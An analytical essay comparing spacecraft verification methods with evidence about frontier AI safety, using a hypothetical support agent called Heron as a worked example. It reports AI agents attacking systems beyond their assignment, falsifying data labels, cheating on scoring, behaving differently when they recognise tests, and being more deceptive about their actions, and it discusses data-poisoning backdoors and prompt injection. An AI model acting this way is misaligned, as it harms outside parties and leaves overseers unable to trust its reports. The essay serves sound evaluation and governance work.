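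In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond its assignment. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to capture a hidden string, and planted a second copy of the string in a nearby service outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced in June, mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

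OpenAI says it built no training environments to match this test, though it penalises cheating in training generally. That makes the result better evidence than a score on exercises the model had practised. But OpenAI also warns that two planted services in unusually hard exercises give only limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI's launch post gives the comparison, 48% against 0%, without that warning beside it.

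Astra did less well in other tests. In simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, it caused an unwanted outcome in 3.0% of tasks under its default instructions, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, so

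$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For *p* = 0.1%, this gives 2,995 trials. The same arithmetic gave the 59 fires for Plover's detector.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A failure rate below 0.1% would be excellent for a satellite that has to unfold its array once, but it would allow up to 1,000 failures a day in an AI model that does a million similar tasks a day.

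The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 runs are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and each scenario either always makes the model fail or never does, there are only 30 independent trials. The limit is then about 10% rather than 0.1%.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, and small changes in conditions can greatly change the failure rate. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified none. The control runs support a rate below 0.015%, but at the baseline rate they would have included about 34 failures. Quoting the 0.015% without mentioning the added explanation would understate the baseline rate by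 a factor of more than ten.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same sensitivity in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

### A test that is also a simulation

To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. It removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A monitoring program then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least that uneven would happen less than one time in a thousand.

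This counts as a test because the real model was running. It is also partly analysis, because another AI model simulated the tools and files Astra was using. A simulation needs validating, so OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. That is a fairly good result, although Astra may be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at spotting a simulation.

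The monitor also had a higher category for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, and it placed no actions by either model there. With 54,218 tasks, that supports a rate below about one in 18,000, provided the monitor would have detected such a plan. If it would have caught only half of them, the limit doubles to about one in 9,000. According to OpenAI, this category has only come up in false alarms and in artificial cases made to test the monitor. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

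### How to score a cheat

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but described them as not robust, because they depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the scoring to pass without doing the task.

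An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of four task lengths:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheats | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 32 hours | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 128 hours | 10 | 35 | 55 |

For the same model behavior, the success rate reaches 50% at 8 hours if cheats count as failures, at about 14 hours if they are left out, and at 64 hours if they count as successes.

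How to score tasks on which the model cheated depends on the question. Counting them as failures is right for estimating how much work the model will finish, but it may underestimate its ability if it tried, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Models probably cheat most on tasks they can't do, so excluding the cheats would bias the sample by removing hard tasks.

The rule for scoring cheating matters more for some models than for others. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rule would hardly affect a time horizon for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it might almost entirely determine one for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

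Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem even when no model cheats. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, tends to reward long ones, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Astra beats the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra by 58.3 to 57.0 after the adjustment, but loses by 56.9 to 58.7 without it. NASA and ECSS would want the project to set the scoring rule before the test, for the same reason that Plover's team wrote down when the clock should start.

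### Red teams and supervised trials

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

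NASA would probably call this a demonstration, since the main finding is that the model can do it at all, which one success would have shown. The other eleven successes turn it into a modest test, because if the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all twelve attempts less than one time in twenty.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. AISI also stressed that the result is a minimum for what the models can do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but a better setup might have helped it, so its failures are weaker evidence about its abilities than the twelve successes are about GPT-6.2 Astra's.

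The fire service wants proof that the Plover satellite can do something, and a demonstration can provide it. But much of the safety argument for an AI model consists of claims that it can't or won't do something, and a demonstration can only refute such claims.

The strength of a clean red-team result depends on how hard the attackers tried. On OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to plant malicious instructions in material it was reading. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks it had selected from its public competitions, and estimated that attacks would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different attackers, and the second allows repeated tries, as a real attacker would have. When Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) in Opus 5.5, the reader needs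 to know how many people looked, how skilled they were and how long they spent.

Supervised trials add human participants. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, using one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes the results. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the second. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

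The participants' statements are opinions about something they didn't try. A control group working without the model would measure the difference. The sample is also small, since 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The trial does show, as no benchmark could, that experts using the model still produced plans that graders found unconvincing. That result might change with more practice, because some teams had trouble with the software around the model.

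### Arguments from comparison, trend and theory

Developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5 and novel biological and chemical weapons, finding that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

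Under ECSS's categories, a newly trained model would be a modified product at best and couldn't be qualified by similarity. Applying this standard to Anthropic is a little unfair, because Anthropic tested the new model and then compared the results, whereas the Genesis team dropped its centrifuge test. But modest differences can add up from one model to the next, which is why ECSS doesn't allow one similarity argument to rest on another. A developer could follow the same rule by comparing every new model with a fixed reference.

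A trend across models also counts as analysis. In the expert trial, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The next model's figure would be about 22 days if it rises by the same number of days, or about 27 if it rises by the same ratio. Two data points can't show which pattern holds, and every forecast of a future model lies outside the domain of validation.

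The uncertainty matters most near a limit. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3. The estimate was for an internal model other than Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close and argues that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. For Plover, the question would be whether the margin is larger than the uncertainty, and here it clearly isn't. Mowshowitz also complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have triggered its biology threshold.

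Interpretability researchers measure activity inside a network and try to work out what it represents. Anthropic used this method to conclude that Claude Mythos 5 was aware it was overstepping when it took reckless actions for a user. A behavioural test could hardly show this awareness, because a model that didn't understand the rule would act the same way as one that ignored it.

The reliability of such methods can itself be tested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This is fault injection applied to the auditors. It shows that the methods can find a planted goal,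 but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one.

A safety case combines evidence from all these methods into one argument. For its judgement that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, Anthropic refers to a separate risk report from August 2026. ECSS would treat such a document more as a verification report, which brings results together, than as a verification method.

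### Reading the data, the code and the records

Some of the most important claims in a system card concern how the developer trained the model. OpenAI says it built two of its evaluations after Astra's training finished. It also says it is fairly confident that training didn't directly grade the model's written reasoning to any significant degree. Testing can't confirm the dates, but an inspector with access to the records could do so quickly. The public has to trust OpenAI about the dates.

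Records also reveal ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original runs. Inspections are meant to catch such errors by comparing the configuration with the test plan.

Training data is much harder to inspect. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 documents in a training set of 100 million were malicious, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 1.2 million to have a 95% chance of drawing even one. Reading the sample at a minute per document would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years' work for one person, who would also have to recognise a malicious document on sight.

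Automatic filters can search all the data, but only for patterns that someone thought to describe. Inspecting the data can therefore show that the developer excluded a known source or removed a known kind of document, but not that the data contain nothing harmful.

### Evaluation awareness

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. Spacecraft hardware has no equivalent, since a reaction wheel responds to a given vibration the same way whether or not it is being tested.

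The closest precedent for evaluation awareness in AI models is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars' software could recognise an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during the test. Engineers had written that software on purpose, and an inspector with the code could have found it, but developers don't write evaluation awareness into an AI model as a line of code.

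In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a training method meant to stop models from secretly withholding or distorting information. Such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

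The newer figures for evaluation awareness are higher. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because awareness was so high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary from launch day, reports the halved flags in the Codex simulation but doesn't mention evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and he takes similar test scores from a more aware model as a sign of losing ground.

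The zero-failure calculation shows how much this could matter. Take the worst case, in which a model that recognises a test never fails it, and let *a* be the share of runs in which it does. Only the other runs say anything about ordinary use, so the highest plausible failure rate after *n* clean runs is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Informative runs out of 2,995 | Failure rate ruled out |
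|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 50% | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 95% | About 150 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Awareness in half the runs would only double the limit, and more testing could make up for that. But nobody knows the true share of runs with awareness, because these measurements count only what the model writes in its reasoning, and Anthropic found that awareness in Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized".

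That reasoning differs from spacecraft telemetry, which engineers read because the sensors have no stake in the result. A model's reasoning is its own account of what it is doing, and training can change how much that account contains. OpenAI acknowledges that it is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning than it was with earlier models. The reasoning is still useful when it reveals a problem, but when it reveals none, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that no problem exists.

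Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the tests exaggerate the danger. But other developers' models have wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before doing real damage, so AISI is running further experiments. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI used a full simulation so that no attack could reach a real system.

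A test-like-you-fly review would record evaluation awareness as an exception, which seems right, but the exception would be hard to clear. Plover's team could remove the ground power supply and run the satellite on its battery because it knew exactly which difference it was removing. Nobody has a complete list of the cues a model could use to recognize a test.

### Whether the four methods suit AI

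Sorting AI evidence this way is useful because it separates measurements from arguments, which system cards often put side by side. It also shows what is missing, which in the public cards is mostly inspection by anyone outside the company. Some of the structure already exists in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which groups its biological evaluations by the risk threshold they help assess and keeps "additional informational assessments" separate. A reader can therefore tell which results bear on which decision.

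The argument against sorting the evidence this way is that engineers' confidence in each method comes from experience with hardware. ECSS puts test first, but when the question is what an AI model will choose to do, a clean result on a test the model recognised as a test may deserve less weight than a careful review of how the developer trained it. The label "test" also covers both a medical quiz and 20,000 runs of one deception scenario, and a reader who sees "verified by test" may trust either as much as a vibration test.

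An alternative is to sort the evidence by the claim it supports. One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing how often it does something under stated conditions requires enough independent trials. Showing what it would do in untried conditions requires an argument, no matter how many trials have been run. This sorting reflects the strength of the evidence better, but it doesn't record who did what, which a reviewer also needs to know.

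The four methods work reasonably well for recording what people did, provided that nobody also adopts the ECSS ranking of them. Classifying a result still takes care, because ECSS requires a test to use a representative environment. If a model behaves differently because it has recognised the simulation, the environment wasn't representative in the way that mattered most. A strict reader of the standard would then classify the result as analysis and ask for the argument that connects it to real use.

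## A worked verification matrix for an AI system, and where the comparison fails

A company that gives a frontier AI model a single job can write requirements for that job, as the fire service did for its detector. Suppose a firm that makes payroll software wants an AI agent to answer its support email and fix bugs in its code. The agent, Heron, runs on a frontier model that the firm rents from an AI developer. Heron can read the support inbox, send replies, run programs on a test server, and propose changes to the code, which an engineer has to approve. It handles about 500 tasks a day. Six of its requirements might be:

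- HRN-1: Heron shall act only on the accounts, files and recipients that the task's authorisation lists.
- HRN-2: Heron shall meet HRN-1 when an email or file it reads contains instructions from an attacker.
- HRN-3: Heron shall refuse every emailed request to change the bank account that receives somebody's salary.
- HRN-4: Heron shall start no new action more than 30 seconds after an administrator presses stop.
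- HRN-5: Heron shall record every action in a log that it cannot change.
- HRN-6: Heron shall take a seriously harmful action that nobody asked for in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.

HRN-1 and HRN-2 cover different failures, though they look like duplicates. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The practices define a control incident by the agent's "uninstructed" actions, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by an attacker's planted text counts as instructed. If the firm used only that definition, it could report zero control incidents in a month when attackers were controlling Heron by email.

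HRN-4 has a real counterpart in OpenAI's research systems, which stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). HRN-6 still needs a written definition of "seriously harmful", with examples, before anyone starts counting.

On release day, the matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Method | Level | Stage | Evidence | Exceptions | Who closes it | Closed before release? |
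|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRN-1: scope | Test, review of design | Model with tools; whole deployment | Before release; trial | 3,000 varied simulated tasks, no departures; permission settings | No live internet; invented customers; model may recognise the test; short tasks | Head of security | **No** |
| HRN-2: scope under attack | Test | Model with tools | Before release; every three months | 400 attacks by three testers, none successful | Real attackers have more time | Head of security | **No** |
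| HRN-3: refusal | Review of design, test | Model; whole deployment | Before release | Heron's account can't write to bank records; 600 conversations, all refused | Staff wrote the conversations | Head of payroll | Yes |
| HRN-4: stop | Test | Whole deployment | Before release | 300 stops, slowest 22 seconds | 5 copies running; service may need 40 | Head of IT | Yes, for up to 5 copies |
| HRN-5: log | Review of design, test | Whole deployment | Before release | Write-once storage; 50 attempts to alter it failed | None found | Outside auditor | Yes |
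| HRN-6: rare harm | Test in service | Whole deployment | Service | None yet | Reviewers may miss some harm | Managing director | **No** |

### The rows that stay open

The three rows that close depend mainly on ordinary software around the model. HRN-3 closes because Heron's account has no permission to write to the bank records. The evidence would be much weaker if it relied on the model's refusals. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Because a user can change the context gradually until the model agrees, the firm tested whole conversations. Heron also writes code, so it could get around the permission by proposing a change that redirects payments. Review by the engineer who approves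 code changes is therefore part of the evidence for HRN-3.

For HRN-4, the stop button should cut off Heron's accounts from outside, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The test should include a script that Heron scheduled the day before, since it could still run after Heron has stopped.

HRN-1 can't be closed in the same way. Software can block unlisted email addresses, but Heron needs broad access to the test server to fix bugs, and only the model's behaviour keeps it to the files on the list. The 3,000 clean tasks rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still allow one departure from the list every two days.

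HRN-6 may never be closed. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, or 600 days at Heron's workload, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. A 30-day trial of 15,000 tasks without a failure would support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. As with Plover's checks in orbit, the firm has to decide before release whether it can accept that weaker limit, and what it will do if the trial goes badly.

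### What carries over from spacecraft

Writing requirements down is useful even before anyone runs a test, because someone has to decide, for example, whether Heron may write to a customer's accountant. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies ask operators to define the intended boundaries and scope of action for each agent.

The exceptions column transfers easily too. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and has built an offline collection of web pages for its agents to use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The precaution is sensible, but customers' agents browse live sites, so in spacecraft terms it is also a difference from flight. If Heron's tests also ran offline, the firm should ask what they could miss, such as how Heron reacts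 when a real site locks it out.

NASA's warning on results from outside the domain of validation also works for Heron:

> WARNING: The test tasks lasted 40 minutes, but staff will give Heron some tasks lasting 6 hours, nine times as long. If the chance of leaving scope is the same in every minute, the limit of 0.1% per task becomes about 0.9%. If the chance grows during a task, the limit is unknown.

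Some evidence supports the worse case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

A change to the system should reopen the rows it affects, as it does for a satellite. Suppose the firm gives Heron access to staff calendars. HRN-2 reopens because invitations contain text from strangers, and HRN-4 reopens if Heron can now schedule actions for later. HRN-5 needs a check that the log covers the new tool. Without a matrix, people tend to miss such links. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety cases leave their assumptions implicit, which makes the analysis of each change informal and subjective. The firm should also require the developer to notify it before changing the rented model.

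OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is a good example of partial evidence before release. The company gave staff limited, monitored access, saw failures that its evaluations had missed, and paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. The replays were imperfect because the model doesn't always repeat an action and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly.

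### Where the comparison breaks down

Heron has a specification only because the firm gave it one job. The developer of the underlying model sells it for thousands of jobs and can't write requirements for all of them. The developer can set limits on a few dangerous abilities, but *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that such thresholds lacked rigorous justification. The best response is for the developer to verify a short list of prohibitions and for each customer to verify its own use. This leaves a gap, because most customers probably have no staff who could fill in a matrix.

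Spacecraft engineers can also extrapolate with some confidence, because they understand how heat moves through metal. No comparable theory connects Heron's behaviour on a 40-minute task to its behaviour on a 6-hour one. The firm can test 6-hour tasks directly, but only because somebody knew that length mattered. It can't do the same for a kind of email that nobody has sent yet. The hardest case is an action that a model would take only when a rare opportunity arises, since tests may never present one.

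Similarity between versions is weak evidence. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A customer who had closed HRN-1 by similarity would have been wrong. The reply to this objection is strong because the firm can rerun every test on each new version, but the rerun covers only the behaviour the matrix lists.

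Evaluation awareness is harder to answer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting thresholds that block further progress. The firm could refuse to close HRN-1 on test evidence if the model noticed the test in more than, say, 10% of runs. But a model can notice a test without writing that it has. The other option is to rely on permissions and on monitoring real work. A model might behave better when it knows it is monitored, but that matters less if the monitoring is permanent and covers everything it does.

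The harm can also fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If Plover's camera fails, the fire service loses pictures it paid for, but if Heron leaks a salary file, the victims are employees of the firm's customers. Testing an AI system can hurt outsiders too, which is unusual when testing a satellite in a vacuum chamber. The UK's AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The firm should therefore close HRN-4 and HRN-5 before it starts the tests for HRN-1.

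A re-entering satellite can also hit a stranger, but the fire service can't waive Plover's re-entry limit because it comes from the operating licence. The firm can protect outsiders in the same way, by tracing HRN-3 to its customer contracts and to data protection law, and by marking the row as one its own managers can't waive.

### Copies, repetition and rollback

AI developers also have advantages over spacecraft engineers. Heron's 3,000 test tasks took 2,000 hours of running time, but 100 copies running in parallel finished them in 20 hours. If a test ruins a copy, it is easy to replace. The distinction between qualification and acceptance nearly disappears, because copying a file doesn't introduce workmanship defects, and a checksum (a short number calculated from the file) can show that the copy is exact.

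But all the copies share every flaw. If a trick email works on one copy of Heron, it will probably work on all 40 in the same hour. The backup switches on Genesis also shared a flaw, but there were only a few of them.

Staged release helps if the stage is large enough. Suppose Heron does something harmful once in 2,000 tasks. A month at 50 tasks a day gives 1,500 tasks, and the chance of seeing the problem at least once is only

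$$1 - (1 - 1/2000)^{1500} \approx 0.53.$$

Running the month at the full 500 tasks a day would almost certainly reveal it, but would also cause seven or eight harmful actions on average.

The firm can roll back to an earlier version in minutes, but rollback can't recall a sent email. For the first month, Heron should therefore only draft replies, and a person should read and send them. Plover's camera cover opens late in commissioning because that step can't be undone either.

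### Safety cases and their critics

Even if all six rows closed, the matrix wouldn't show that Heron was safe enough to use, because somebody still has to argue that these are the right six rows. A safety case provides that argument. Kelly (2003) described how European regulators had moved away from prescriptive safety codes and instead made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems were acceptably safe. This approach is attractive because developers have to think about safety themselves rather than just follow rules somebody else wrote.

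This argument is strong for frontier AI, where nobody yet knows what the rules should be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes it for both company self-regulation and government regulation. AISI expects safety cases to combine experiments, theory and mathematics with facts about the deployment. It would also count a well-motivated red team's failure to break the safeguards as evidence. Its template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities was a proof of concept, and AISI said it didn't yet know the best way to write these cases.

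OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A model can misbehave while it is still learning by trial and error. The guidelines include manual review of training data, write-once storage of agents' records, and alerts that automatically pause a run, but they don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says the new complexity at each level of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

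Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes two of her objections. She argues that a team that starts from the conclusion that its system is safe will look for evidence that agrees, and that a case written after the design is finished comes too late to change much. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson raised the more fundamental objection that engineers were adopting goal-based approaches without techniques to show whether the goals had been met. She wrote that "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate."

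She was writing about safety cases in general, but her point is even stronger for AI. A safety case for Plover can cite a bending model that somebody compared with a real satellite. One for HRN-6 would have to cite a few thousand simulated tasks and an argument that real ones are similar. The two safety cases could look equally solid if they had the same neat structure.

Hawkins, who wants to keep safety cases, replies that a good one also has to explain why the system may be unsafe. He offers a method for countering these weaknesses and keeping the case from becoming a paperwork exercise. The method deals with bias and timing, but it can't supply a missing technique. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that frontier AI safety cases have diverged from established methods in safety-critical industries, which limits their effectiveness. Following those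 methods more closely would help with the argument's structure, but probably much less with the evidence.

Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* proposes enforcing constraints on what the whole system can do instead of trying to prevent individual parts from failing. This approach fits Heron's matrix well, because HRN-3 to HRN-5 closed through constraints of this kind. For HRN-1, HRN-2 and HRN-6, the firm can add more constraints, but each one makes Heron less useful, and an agent that could do no harm probably couldn't answer email. Whatever the constraints don't cover needs an argument, and the safety case should state plainly that this argument is its weakest part.

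### What laws and company frameworks already ask for

Parts of a matrix already exist in law. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, requires large developers to publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both that law and the EU AI Act. Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. This requirement is close to ECSS's rule on re-verifying after a change.

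Company policies supply other columns of the matrix. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and that they scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

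The column for who closes a row is the weakest. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Plover's customer had to sign before a row could close, but here the supplier closes its own rows, and the people who might be harmed have no representative in the decision. Outside evaluators supply evidence but don't decide whether it is enough. The exceptions column also seems to have no direct equivalent in these rules, although good system cards mention many exceptions.

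Few of the newer proposals would be binding. The US agencies' practices are voluntary, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it doesn't seek to mandate requirements, though its work could inform later standards. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules, as Lehane (2026) set out in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would work like a hold point in a spacecraft programme, where work stops until someone has approved the evidence. The proposal would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but leaves open who would enforce them. OpenAI's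 chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, whereas a NASA reviewer would ask for a requirement that somebody else can measure.
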